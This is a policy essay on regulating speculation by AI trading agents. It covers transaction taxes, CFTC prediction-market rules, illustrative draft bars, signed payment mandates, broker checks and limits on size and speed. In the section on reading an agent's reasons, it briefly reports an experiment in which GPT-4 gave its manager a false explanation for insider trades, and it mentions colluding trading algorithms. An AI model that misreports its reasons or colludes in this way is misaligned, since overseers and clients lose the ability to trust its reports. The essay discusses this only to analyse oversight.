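A transaction tax discourages frequent trading without banning it, in effect using the holding period to identify speculation. If every purchase and sale is taxed at 0.5%, a saver who holds a share for thirty years pays 1% in total, while a speculator who buys and sells every week pays about 52% of his stake each year.

Sweden introduced a tax at these rates in 1984 and doubled them in 1986. Investors could avoid it by trading Swedish shares through foreign brokers. *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market* (Umlauf, 1993) reports that 60% of the trading in the eleven most active Swedish shares moved to London after the rates doubled. Share prices in Stockholm didn't become steadier.

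In 1989 Sweden extended the tax to bonds. The rate on a five-year bond was only 0.003%, or 30 kronor on a trade of a million. *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) reports that bond trading fell by 85% in the first week, and trading in bond futures by 98%. The government had hoped the bond tax would raise 1.5 billion kronor a year, but it never raised more than about 80 million. Sweden had abolished the whole scheme by the end of 1991.

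France designed its tax better. Since August 2012, anyone who buys shares in a large French company has had to pay it wherever the trade takes place, so trading in London doesn't avoid it. The rate was 0.2% at first and has since gone up. But the tax applies only to shares a buyer still holds at the end of the day, so it misses day traders. At the original rate, a saver who bought €10,000 of shares for her retirement paid €20, while someone who bought the same shares and sold them all the same day paid nothing. Market makers are also exempt.

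Several groups of economists compared the taxed shares with smaller French companies or with foreign ones:

| Study | Trading volume | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Becchetti, Ferrari and Trenta (2014), *The Impact of the French Tobin Tax* | Fell | Prices varied less within the day |
| Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk (2016), *The Impact of the French Securities Transaction Tax on Market Liquidity and Volatility* | Fell | No clear effect on volatility, or on how far trades moved prices |
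| Colliard and Hoffmann (2017), *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity* | Fell | Markets worked somewhat worse; long-term investors held more of the shares |

The last study comes closest to showing that a tax can shift ownership away from speculators. But even in that study, prices didn't become more accurate and shares didn't become easier to trade, which were the expected benefits of driving speculators out.

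### Prediction markets and the direction of American policy

American regulators once required futures contracts to have a use other than speculation. Before 2000, an exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for each new contract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The agency asked whether people could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging, or for setting prices in the underlying trade, "on more than an occasional basis". Congress dropped this economic-purpose test in 2000, and exchanges have since been able to list most contracts by certifying that they comply with the law.

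In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC the power to block contracts on events that involve war, terrorism, assassination, crime or gaming, if they are contrary to the public interest. The CFTC used this power in 2023 to stop Kalshi, the largest American prediction market, from offering contracts on which party would control Congress. The agency revived a form of the economic-purpose test and found that the contracts were of little use for hedging. It also argued that they involved gaming because buying one amounted to betting.

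A federal court rejected the second argument in 2024. It ruled that the event matters, not the trade, and that an election isn't a game. A rule for AI agents would have to judge a trade by why someone makes it, which the court said the CFTC couldn't do under this law. The existing law offers little help, but Congress or a state could pass one that allows this.

The CFTC has since changed direction. It dropped its appeal in 2025, and in February 2026 it withdrew a plan to ban whole categories of event contracts, which its chairman, Michael Selig, dismissed as a "frolic into merit regulation" (Markets Media, *CFTC Withdraws Event Contracts Rule Proposal*, 2026). In June it proposed a more permissive rule. Under that rule, usefulness for hedging would count in a contract's favour, but a contract with no hedging use could still be acceptable if its price gave people useful information. A hotel,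 for instance, might want to know how far the local team is likely to get in the playoffs.

The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026. Sieroty (2026) reports in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* that it allows most contracts on the results of professional and college sports. It bars contracts on players' injuries, referees' decisions, fights and single actions in a game, and on casino games of chance. The rule takes effect 60 days after official publication.

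The day before, the CFTC had proposed some protections for ordinary customers. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, lists restrictions on advertising, "risk-free" bonuses, displaying prices as a bookmaker's odds, and paying by credit card. These limit how companies sell bets and how customers pay for them, but don't forbid speculation.

Many states still regard sports contracts as gambling that they have the right to regulate. This year the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with Nevada that Kalshi's sports contracts are bets and not swaps, which would put them outside the CFTC's exclusive control. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, had sided with the CFTC. Kalshi now argues that the new rule makes part of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning out of date, and it plans to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

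The CFTC is trying to settle the same question through its rules. In October it excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed to add event contracts to that definition (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). The attorneys general of 43 states and the District of Columbia have asked the agency to withdraw that proposal (Tupikova, 2026, *State Attorneys General Urge CFTC to Withdraw Swap Rule*).

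The dispute affects markets where consumers traded $30.8 billion in November, according to an analyst's estimate that Sieroty quotes. Sports contracts made up $18.8 billion, slightly more than Americans bet through online sportsbooks. Trading on the prediction markets that the CFTC oversees came to a little over $25 billion in all of 2025, by the agency's count.

A bar on speculation by AI agents would therefore go against the direction of federal policy, but not necessarily against the reasoning behind it. The CFTC defends event contracts partly because their prices combine what many people know. The trading agents that Wang tested added no new information to the market. If agents on prediction markets don't either, the CFTC's argument would do little to justify letting them bet. But Wang tested agents on shares, and a model may well have more to contribute on a question that few people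 have studied.

### What carries over to AI agents

In several of these cases, regulators or courts first asked about intentions but later relied on something easier to observe. American judges came to accept a right to delivery, and bank regulators dropped the purpose test for the biggest traders. The simpler tests also had problems. The onion ban stopped growers from hedging on an exchange, and the French tax charges savers but misses day traders. A full bar on AI agents would face the same choice between a simple test and one based on purpose. If it covered everything except clear hedges, it would catch a lot of ordinary saving. If it depended on purpose, people would learn to state an acceptable one in their instructions.

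Exemptions would be harder to police for agents than they were for banks. Large banks have compliance departments and work with government examiners year-round. Robinhood's agentic accounts are numerous and mostly small. Few of their holders could document a hedge, and no regulator could examine them all. An exemption for market making would also be tempting to abuse, because any agent that posts standing offers to buy and sell looks a little like a market maker.

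A bar on speculation by agents would also cause trading to move, and where it went would matter more than how much moved. If customers still used agents for research but approved each order themselves, the bar would have achieved much of its purpose, as the Volcker Rule did when traders left insured banks for investment firms. If customers moved their agents to crypto wallets and foreign exchanges that don't check identity, the bar would have made the agents harder to supervise. This may be easier than it was for Swedish investors to avoid a tax by using a foreign broker, since an agent may need only a new wallet.

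The evidence on liquidity is less applicable to AI agents. The Volcker Rule and the short-selling bans hurt markets because they removed traders who did a large share of the business. AI agents still do very little of the trading in big markets, so barring them now would do those markets almost no harm. That would change if agents became important buyers and sellers, which is a reason to decide early.

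### Reading an agent's reasons

The biggest difference from earlier cases is that an AI agent's instructions are in writing. A judge in the 1880s had to guess whether two grain traders had meant to deliver. An investigator with access to an agent's records could read its principal's instruction to "buy on Monday and sell by Friday if it goes up", and see what the agent looked up and considered before each order.

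The investigator could also rerun an agent's decision under different conditions, which is impossible with a human trader. Suppose an agent sells corn futures and gives the farmer's crop as its reason. The investigator could give the same model the same news and prices, but tell it that the farmer has no crop. If it still sold as many contracts, the crop was probably not the reason. She would need the exact version of the model that the farmer used, and would have to repeat the test many times because identical runs can differ.

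However, the reason an agent writes down may not be the real one. In an Apollo Research experiment, GPT-4 gave its manager a false explanation for its insider trades. A log of the agent's reasoning is better evidence than a report it writes afterwards, but the log can also omit things that affected the decision.

The records also show only what the principal chose to write. A man who owns no trucks can tell his agent to hedge his haulage firm's fuel costs, and the agent may sincerely try to do so. The agent would then log every trade as a hedge, and only the man's business accounts would show that he was betting.

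## How a bar could be written and enforced

If only a man's business accounts can show whether he owns trucks, a rule against speculation has to specify who must produce such evidence and what happens to people who can't. The three drafts below do this for the narrow, middle and full bars. They are illustrations with invented numbers and don't come from any actual proposal.

In the drafts, a "provider" is the company that offers an agent to its principal. A "financial firm" is any broker, exchange, bank or payment company that carries out the agent's transactions. The drafts bind the provider rather than the developer because several companies may have built parts of one agent. Robinhood's *Friday Agent Agreement*, written for a test version of an agent inside its app, describes another company's language model connected to Robinhood's trading tools. Robinhood would be the provider of that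 agent. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer would be her own provider.

### Illustrative draft of the narrow bar

1. A financial firm must not carry out a trade for an AI agent until it has verified the identity of the agent's principal.
2. Clause 1 does not cover payments for goods and services the agent uses, currency exchanges needed for those payments, hedges of the agent's running costs, or purchases of diversified funds.
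3. The firm must be able to prove that it checked. An agent that relies on clause 2 to make a payment or a hedge must supply a bill or a price quotation.
4. Anyone who lends an agent her name, or deliberately sets one up so that nobody can direct it, answers for its trades as its principal.
5. A firm that breaks clause 1 pays up to ten times what it earned from the trade, and freezes the agent's account until someone proves ownership.

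This draft forbids all trades by agents without a verified principal, except those that are plainly harmless. It doesn't mention speculation, so nobody has to work out why an agent bought a token. The firm pays the fine because an ownerless agent can lose only what is in its wallet.

### Illustrative draft of the middle bar

1. A financial firm must not accept an AI agent's order to trade unless the principal has signed a mandate. The mandate must name the assets, the conditions for buying and selling them, a maximum amount, and an end date no more than 90 days away.
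2. Clause 1 does not cover diversified funds, hedges of a risk that the principal has declared in writing, or agents whose provider accepts an investment adviser's duties for every trade they choose.
3. The firm must check each order against the mandate and keep both for five years. The principal does not have to prove a need.
4. A provider must not offer an agent that trades outside clauses 1 and 2.
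5. A firm that accepts a forbidden order pays a fine and returns its fees. The rule gives the principal no right to a refund of her losses.

The customer who buys $100 of stock after each 2% drop could comply by adding a selling condition and an end date. The instruction "Grow this $2,000" would not comply unless a company took responsibility for the agent's choices. The last clause rules out automatic refunds because they would let customers keep the gains from forbidden trades and reclaim the losses.

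### Illustrative draft of the full bar

1. Nobody may use an AI agent to speculate, and no financial firm may carry out an agent's trade if it has good reason to think the trade is speculative.
2. Clause 1 does not cover goods bought for use, hedges no larger than the risk they reduce, diversified funds, or orders that a person approves one at a time.
3. If an agent sells an asset within 60 days of buying it, the firm must treat the trade as speculative unless the principal shows why she needed the money.
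4. Before an agent's first trade in derivatives or event contracts, its principal must file a statement of the risk she wants to hedge and its size. The firm may rely on the statement unless it knows something that would make a reasonable person doubt it.
5. A principal who breaks clause 1 gives up the profit and may not trade through an agent for a year. A firm pays a fine only if it ignored evidence.

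Clause 3 revives the Volcker Rule's original 60-day presumption, and clause 4 copies the American treatment of a farmer's swap with a bank. Both replace a question about motive with a fact that a firm can look up. These tests give crude results in some cases. For example, the customer with the 2% rule could escape the presumption by holding her shares for 61 days.

The drafts depend on whether a firm checked a name, whether an order matched a mandate, and how large the principal's risk was, not on what the agent intended. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) explains why a test based on intent would cause trouble. American law defines spoofing, a form of market manipulation, as placing an order "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone can trade on it. If an AI agent places and withdraws orders by its own logic, it is unclear whose intention counts.

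### What the model's developer can do

A developer can train its models to turn down speculative instructions, or to ask what the money is for. Every copy of the model would then behave this way, even one connected to a foreign broker. But the model has only the facts its principal supplies, so someone who falsely claims to be hedging would still get the trade. Training also does little about open-weight models, because people can retrain them.

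Usage policies are a second tool, and some are stricter on paper than the full bar. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to "automate actions like stock trading or other investment transactions". Read literally, that would rule out a monthly purchase of an index fund.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover all its services. They prohibit real-money gambling and the automation of "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Sensitive areas include financial activities. A transaction is high-stakes if it materially affects someone's important interests, so a $100 share purchase may not qualify. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to approved partners.

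Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review any personalised recommendation to buy, sell or hold a specific investment before someone acts on it. Anthropic also tells consumers in its terms not to rely on its services "to buy or sell securities".

Even so, Robinhood publishes instructions for connecting both ChatGPT and Claude to a trading account. A customer whose Claude agent buys shares while she is at work probably breaches those consumer terms, unless Anthropic has agreed otherwise. The policies seem designed to protect people from unreviewed financial advice, and they depend on whether a human checked the decision, not on whether the trade was speculative. They are weak evidence that developers would enforce a ban on speculation.

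A developer has some advantages as an enforcer. If it runs the model on its own servers, it can read the principal's instruction and the agent's reasoning, and it could notice ten thousand customers giving nearly the same order. It can also impose sanctions, which at Anthropic range from a warning to loss of access. But it knows only what the principal or her agent reveals about her finances, and customers may not want an AI company to search their conversations for signs of gambling.

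### Mandates that a shop can check

If someone's AI agent tries to buy something from an online shop, the shop needs to know whether it may take that person's money. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists three facts that outsiders should be able to verify: that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions.

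The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025, is one way to provide this proof. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins, is now developing it further. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase without the customer present works roughly like this:

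1. The agent writes two open mandates. The checkout mandate lists acceptable shoes and shops, and the payment mandate sets the price limit and an end date.
2. Ordinary software, not a language model, shows her both mandates. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs them with her private key. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
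3. The price falls to $95. The shop signs a checkout that lists the shoes and the price.
4. The agent signs two closed mandates for this purchase. Each contains a hash of the checkout, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the checkout.
5. The company that holds her card details checks the payment against her limits and releases a payment token. The card network may check it too.
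6. The shop confirms that the hash matches its own checkout and that the shoes meet her conditions. It then takes the payment, and the agent gets signed receipts.

If a buyer later complains that she never wanted the shoes her agent bought, the mandates and receipts show what she approved. In one variant, the agent's provider signs for her, which is weaker evidence of her approval.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a customer can set, which cover the payee, payment method, amount, total budget, frequency and date, but not the purpose. Developers may add new kinds of limit, but they must supply a procedure for checking each one. A computer can check that an agent buys no more than ten corn contracts, but nobody has a procedure for checking whether the customer really needs them.

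AP2 also divides the information to protect privacy. The shop gets the list of goods, while the card company gets the payee, the amount and the hash, which doesn't reveal what is in the basket. In another of AP2's examples, a customer orders two concert tickets for no more than $1,000, and neither the shop nor the card company could tell whether the customer means to resell them.

Signed mandates are much more useful for the middle bar, which depends only on whether the principal chose the strategy. AP2 is built for shopping, so a regulator would have to extend the format to brokers' orders. A broker's computer could then compare every order with the mandate and reject any that fall outside it. Mandates would also help enforce the narrow bar, because an ownerless agent has no principal to sign one.

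A technical weakness is that an agent could reuse an authorisation. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting a second open mandate until the shop or card company has rejected the first, but a faulty agent may do so anyway. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes an extension by Lan and colleagues that makes each authorisation work only once, even when an agent runs several transactions at the same time.

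A regulator could base the full bar on *Policy Cards* (2025), which proposes machine-readable files of rules that an agent must follow as it works. In its example of a bank's payment agent, each rule refers to evidence, such as the result of an identity check. A card for a trading agent could block futures trades until a hedging statement is on file. The card would confirm only that the statement had been filed, not that the trucks it mentions exist.

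### The broker's checks before a trade

American stockbrokers already have to screen orders by computer. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, which dates from 2010, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. Their systems must:

- reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit;
- reject orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and apparent duplicates;
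- block people who may not trade a particular security;
- admit only people and accounts that the broker has authorised;
- send immediate reports of completed trades to the broker's surveillance staff.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for other registered brokers. It therefore couldn't leave the credit checks to a customer's AI agent. The chief executive must certify the system every year.

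The rule has no test for motive, so a $100 bet passes as easily as a $100 retirement contribution. It also covers only securities, which excludes the corn futures and most of the crypto trades that a bar would target. But it does show that a regulator can require a check on every order without severely slowing the market, and comparing each order with a signed mandate would be another check of the same kind.

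It is less clear whether brokers must supervise the agents themselves. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, states in *GenAI* that its rules, including the duty to have a reasonable system of supervision, apply whatever technology a firm uses. The Next Web called it an open question whether autonomous trading for ordinary customers satisfies that duty and the Market Access Rule. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress asked the SEC whether a broker is relieved of any obligations when a customer uses her own agent. They also asked whether the agency had required approval procedures, transaction logs or limits on order sizes.

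InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that, despite Robinhood's disclaimers, the company's support staff can help settle disputes by comparing a customer's instructions with what her agent did. The middle bar needs the same comparison, but before each order instead of after a complaint.

A broker would have to read the agent's mandate, because the customer's approval setting doesn't reliably show how much the agent decides for itself. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) separates trading agents that "submit approved orders" from those that "execute and adapt", and a broker can see which permission a customer has switched on. But the customer with the 2% rule has switched approvals off, and her agent still only follows instructions.

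Even a complete account history isn't enough to enforce the full bar, because a trade may be hedging a crop, fuel bills or a position at another broker, and the broker sees none of these.

### Banks, card networks and exchanges

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a September 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, makes the broadest case for using financial firms as enforcers. Peter Denton, who wrote the post, works in the Bank's payments division, but the views are his own. He argues that an AI system running across many cloud servers may have no off-switch but can't do much in today's economy without money. Payments pass through a small number of banks, card networks and exchanges, which can observe and block them. These firms already do so to enforce sanctions and anti-money-laundering laws.

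Denton suggests that people could keep their present financial freedom while agents faced extra rules. Possible rules include:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control;
- limits on the purpose, number or value of an agent's payments;
- alerts for unusual activity;
- powers, prepared in advance, to cut agents off in an emergency.

An attraction of this approach is that governments could undo it easily if the fears about agents proved exaggerated.

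His argument is convincing about stopping an agent but less convincing about judging its purchases. He mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. To the card company, that would have looked like an ordinary grocery order. A bank that sees a customer send $500 to her broker can't tell whether the money will go into an index fund or options that expire the same afternoon. A limit based on a payment's purpose would work only for broad categories, such as allowing payments to shops but not to crypto exchanges.

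The bank also has to know when an agent is paying. Robinhood's separate card number for agents makes this easy. If a customer gives an agent the password to her ordinary account, the agent's payments will look like hers.

Firms of this kind could therefore enforce the narrow bar fairly well wherever they are involved, because they already check identities. They would do little to help enforce the middle bar unless they also received the mandates.

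### How many flags would be right?

Suppose a regulator enforced the full bar with software that classifies transactions as speculative or not. Suppose also that 2% of 1,000,000 transactions by agents are speculative, and that the software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

A system that correctly classifies 95% of both speculative and legitimate transactions can still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. If 20,000 of a million transactions are speculative, it would catch 19,000 of them and wrongly flag 49,000 legitimate ones, so only 28% of its 68,000 flags would be right. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take about 5,700 hours, or roughly three years of full-time work for one person. Blocking flagged transactions automatically would stop 49,000 legitimate ones, which could include purchases of plane tickets and groceries.

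The result is very different if the rule covers only accounts with no named principal. Suppose 10,000 of the transactions come from such accounts and 30% of those transactions are speculative.

| | All agents | Accounts with no named principal |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Speculative transactions | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct flags | 19,000 | 2,850 |
| Wrong flags | 49,000 | 350 |
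| Share of flags that are right | 28% | 89% |

The classifier is no better than before. The improvement comes entirely from the higher share of speculation among the accounts it examines. In general, if a share p of transactions is speculative, the share of flags that are right is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p))

If the rate of speculation among the unnamed accounts were also 2%, the figure would still be 28%, but there would be only 680 flags to review. The 30% is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured it.

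Better software could also help. To get above 90% across all agents, the classifier would have to wrongly flag about 0.2% of legitimate transactions instead of 5%. That may be possible for groceries, which look nothing like futures. It is much less plausible for hedges, because a farmer's eleventh contract looks exactly like his tenth. If most legitimate transactions are shopping, a classifier could have a low average error rate and still wrongly flag half the hedges.

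Checking only brokerage accounts would also raise the share of flags that are correct, since far more of the transactions there are speculative. But those accounts contain most of the hedges and retirement savings that would be hardest for a classifier to recognise.

### Where each bar is weakest

People could evade the narrow bar by lending their names to agents. Brokers already have a problem with nominee accounts, which one person opens on behalf of another. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* reports that FINRA has seen such accounts in frauds involving small companies' shares. Some firms had approved accounts automatically despite invalid Social Security numbers. A borrowed name would defeat the narrow bar's main test, while the middle and full bars would still restrict what the agent could trade. Evasion would matter less if the lender had to answer for the agent,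 as the draft provides, because the agent would then have a principal of sorts whom investigators could contact.

Decentralised exchanges also weaken the narrow bar most. They are programs on a blockchain that swap tokens for anyone, so there may be no company to check names or refuse an order. Marino and Juels warn about the anonymity that cryptocurrency gives agents, and an ownerless agent has little reason to trade anywhere else. Most Robinhood and Coinbase customers, by contrast, would probably stay on those platforms.

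Denton answers that an agent using crypto still has to deal with regulated firms when it converts tokens into ordinary money. That helps less if suppliers accept stablecoins directly. Regulators could also approach the company hosting the agent, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that having a wallet doesn't protect an agent from a server shutdown. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) favours "Know Your Agent" checks that would tie each wallet to a model, an operator and a legal principal, though these would work only where somebody asks for them.

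Foreign brokers and exchanges are a greater threat to the full bar. Swedish investors moved their trading to London to avoid a tax of a few per cent, and the full bar would take away a way of trading from people who could move their money abroad. It would also push away professional firms unless it exempted them. The narrow bar gives ordinary customers no reason to leave, and the middle bar gives them only a small one, since they can comply by choosing a strategy themselves.

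Disguising speculation as hedging is also mainly a problem for the full bar. Someone who wants to bet on fuel prices could get around that bar by falsely claiming to run a haulage firm that needs to hedge, and their broker may rely on the claim in good faith. They have no need to lie under the middle bar, which lets them openly instruct their agent to place the bet. Checking claims at random and demanding invoices would catch some people, but each check might cost more than the profit on a small trade.

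The middle bar also has a gap. A customer can ask one AI model to write a detailed strategy, sign it without reading it, and give it to another model to carry out. Her agent then has instructions that name assets, conditions and an end date, but she chose none of them. A rule could require her to wait a day before signing, or to answer a few questions about what the strategy would do if prices fell by half. Some customers would still sign strategies they hadn't read, but their agents could trade only within the signed limits, which is an improvement on "just make money".

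## Alternatives to a bar

Much of the middle bar's benefit would come from requiring a signed mandate that limits the amounts and assets an agent can trade and sets an end date. A regulator could require these limits without forbidding speculation. It could also keep agents' markets partly separate from everyone else's, make someone responsible for every agent, or rely on existing rules.

### An economy for agents

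*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) discusses giving AI agents their own "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where they trade with each other. The economy is permeable to the extent that events inside it affect the outside world, and vice versa.

Robinhood's and Coinbase's agents are at the permeable extreme, since they trade in the same markets as people and with the same money. At the other extreme, a completely sealed economy would be useless, because an agent inside it couldn't book its principal a hotel. Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless someone intervenes.

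A currency that only agents use could make the boundary between their economy and the human one less permeable. Suppose two agents are trying to book the same hotel room for the same week. One could give way in return for some of this currency, then spend it later on something its principal cares about more.

A separate currency might also slow the spread of a crisis. Suppose agents pay each other in credits, and an exchange converts at most 50,000 credits a day at $1 each, with a person approving large requests. Many agents borrow credits to buy something that only agents trade, and its price collapses. If they had borrowed dollars, they might have sold shares within seconds to repay their debts, lowering share prices for other investors too. With credits, they can convert at most $50,000 worth of shares a day, so people would have time to find out what had gone wrong.

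The limit could create new problems. If agents expected credits to lose value, they would all rush to exchange them, and those at the back of the queue might sell theirs at a discount. Agents could also speculate on the credits themselves, since their price could change.

Some local currencies forbid or almost forbid exchange for other money, and encourage people to spend quickly instead of hoarding. Credits like these would be a poor speculative investment and a poor store of wealth for a runaway agent, which would answer part of the misalignment argument. But Tomašev and colleagues also suggest tying some agent currencies to computing power, which is what such an agent would most want to buy.

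The currency could also make agents' competition fairer. If every user started with the same number of credits, a rich user's agent couldn't simply outbid a poor user's for shared resources such as computing time. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's standard that the result is fair if no user would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover credits to her own. They concede that a more capable agent would still bid more cleverly.

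### Paying agents to work on a chosen goal

Tomašev and colleagues would also like to use agent markets for "mission economies", an idea they take from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. Public bodies choose a goal, and the market rewards progress towards it. One of the small trials they suggest is running a university campus's electricity grid, which could work like this:

1. The university decides to cut electricity use at the busiest hours, after consulting the people it affects.
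2. An agent that manages a laboratory's computers moves the heaviest jobs to the night.
3. A program checks the meter and pays the agent in credits.
4. The agent spends the credits on something the laboratory needs, such as priority on another department's equipment.

Of the alternatives to a bar, rewarding agents for saving electricity at useful times best answers the complaint that speculation is wasteful. The agent is still chasing a reward, but it produces a benefit, while a trader who buys the harvest estimate a day early only takes money from someone else.

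Choosing and measuring the goal is difficult. An agent could run the laboratory's machines harder for a week beforehand to make the later saving look bigger. Tomašev and colleagues admit that mission-oriented policies have yet to produce results in many areas where people have proposed them. They also discuss the criticisms that officials favour particular companies or solutions and that progress on one goal can set back another. An agent would also have no reason to join a mission economy if trading memecoins paid better, so this approach would divert some speculation but not all of it.

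### Who controls the boundary?

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that any single actor can decide how permeable the agent economy is, because permeability depends on what everybody does. If one exchange refuses to turn credits into dollars, another can offer the service and collect the fees. The first exchange then loses business without making the boundary any tighter. Economists call this a collective action problem, since each exchange might prefer that they all refuse, but none gains by refusing alone.

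A government could pass a law requiring separation within its own country. But officials would then have to find out which accounts belonged to agents and stop trades from moving abroad or to decentralised exchanges. A bar has the same problems, so separation isn't an easier option.

Tomašev and four co-authors returned to the idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025). They argue that AI with general, human-level abilities might first appear as a network of specialised agents that buy skills from each other, and that sandbox economies could help contain such a network. That gives a stronger reason to control agents' markets, but both papers are proposals without experiments, and nobody has shown how much a boundary would slow a real crisis.

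### Limits on size and speed

The more familiar approach is to let agents speculate but limit the damage. Robinhood's separate accounts and Coinbase's order caps already do this in part. In their letter to the SEC, Foster, Sherman and five other House Democrats also asked about limits on how much money an agent's account may hold and how large its positions may be.

Leverage limits probably do the most good for the least trouble. They greatly reduce forced selling, and regulators can impose them without deciding who is speculating, as the European Union's markets regulator did in 2018. It limited leverage for ordinary customers who trade contracts for difference, which resemble the bets that nineteenth-century courts refused to enforce. The maximum was 30 to 1 for major currencies, 5 to 1 for individual shares and 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies. Brokers also had to make sure that customers couldn't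 lose more than they had deposited.

A loss cap needs more careful design. One kind makes an agent sell everything once it has lost, say, 5%, which protects a single customer but worsens a crash if thousands of agents have the same cap. Another kind only stops the agent from buying more until the customer has looked at the account. It limits her losses less strictly but doesn't add to the selling.

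Trading halts apply to the whole market. In the United States, share trading stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. At 20%, trading stops until the next day. These halts occurred four times in March 2020, each time at the 7% level. A halt gives people time to read the news and buyers time to arrive.

Halts can also backfire. In January 2016 China introduced trading halts at falls of 5% and 7%, and abandoned them within a week. Traders seem to have rushed to sell before a halt could lock them in, and AI agents could sell much faster. Also, no one can halt trading in a token on decentralised exchanges.

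A kill switch stops one trader without stopping the whole market. One would have been useful at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012, when faulty software sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. A bar on speculation wouldn't have helped, since the software was supposed to be carrying out customers' orders. A limit on the firm's total position would have helped, and so would staff who could quickly work out what to switch off.

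However, switching an agent off leaves its holdings in place, and a leveraged position could lose its whole deposit with nobody watching. A sensible kill switch would cancel the agent's unfilled orders and alert its principal, who could then decide what to do with the holdings.

Breeden wants researchers to consider guardrails for the whole market, a possibility she raised in her speech of 30 June. These would be similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, and would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A switch that stopped only AI agents would require brokers to mark every order an agent placed. It would also remove from the market any agents that were buying as prices fell.

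She also suggested studying whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals. An agent might, for example, hold back from selling during a market panic. That would help other investors, but the agent's principal could lose money by waiting. A human fund manager who did this to his clients would be neglecting his duty of loyalty.

Limits on size and speed work well against forced selling and sudden losses but poorly against slow losses, because a customer can lose all her money a little at a time without reaching a daily cap. They also do not prevent collusion. The algorithms in Dou and colleagues' experiment increased their profits by trading less, so a maximum order size would not have affected them. An ownerless agent on a decentralised exchange has no broker to apply any limit.

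### One owner with fifty agents

The weakness of a cap on each agent is that agents are easy to copy. Suppose a rule allows each agent to hold at most $10,000 of any one token. Leo has $500,000 and likes a small token whose price falls by 1% for every $100,000 that people sell.

| | Leo's largest holding | Fall in price if he sells it all |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, $10,000 cap per agent | $10,000 | 0.1% |
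| Fifty agents, $10,000 cap per agent | $500,000 | 5% |
| Fifty agents, $10,000 cap per owner | $10,000 | 0.1% |

With fifty agents, Leo can move the price as much as if there were no cap, although every agent obeys it.

A loss cap on each agent fails in a similar way. Suppose every agent must sell everything once it is down 3%. If the price falls by 3%, Leo's agents sell $485,000 worth of the token between them, which pushes the price down by almost 5% more. The last agent to sell is down nearly 8%, although the cap was meant to limit its loss to 3%.

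The remedy is to apply the cap to everything Leo controls, as American futures law does for large positions. That works if all his agents use one broker, but if he spreads them over several brokers and a dozen crypto wallets, somebody has to find out that they are all his.

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Tomašev and colleagues recommend "proof of personhood", which shows that an account belongs to a unique human. BrightID does this by having verified people vouch for others, and Worldcoin does it by scanning a person's iris. Either method would stop Leo from inventing forty-nine people, but not from paying forty-nine real people to lend him their identities.

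Leverage limits don't have this weakness. If the maximum leverage is two, Leo can hold $1 million of tokens with his $500,000, whether he uses one agent or fifty. He could get around the limit only by borrowing the deposit somewhere else. This is a good reason to set limits as a multiple of the owner's money rather than as a fixed sum.

Even a perfect cap on each owner wouldn't prevent herding. Fifty strangers with one agent each could cause the same 5% fall without breaking any rule.

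### Making someone answer for the agent

Registration would connect each agent to a person or company. Tomašev and colleagues describe a system in which every agent has a digital identifier and carries credentials, which are signed statements that other software can check. For example, a marketplace might certify that an agent has paid for its last hundred purchases. Regulators could have a credential revoked if the agent misbehaved, and the law could even forbid transactions with unregistered agents.

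Registration doesn't have to make everyone's trading public. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. An agent could use one to show a shop that it has enough money for a purchase without disclosing its budget, or that it has a registered owner without disclosing who the owner is. Only the registry would know the owner's identity.

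At the CFTC forum, Selig explained why regulators might want this. According to EconoTimes, he said the current framework assumes regulators can identify each market participant and its role, and that autonomous agents complicate that identification.

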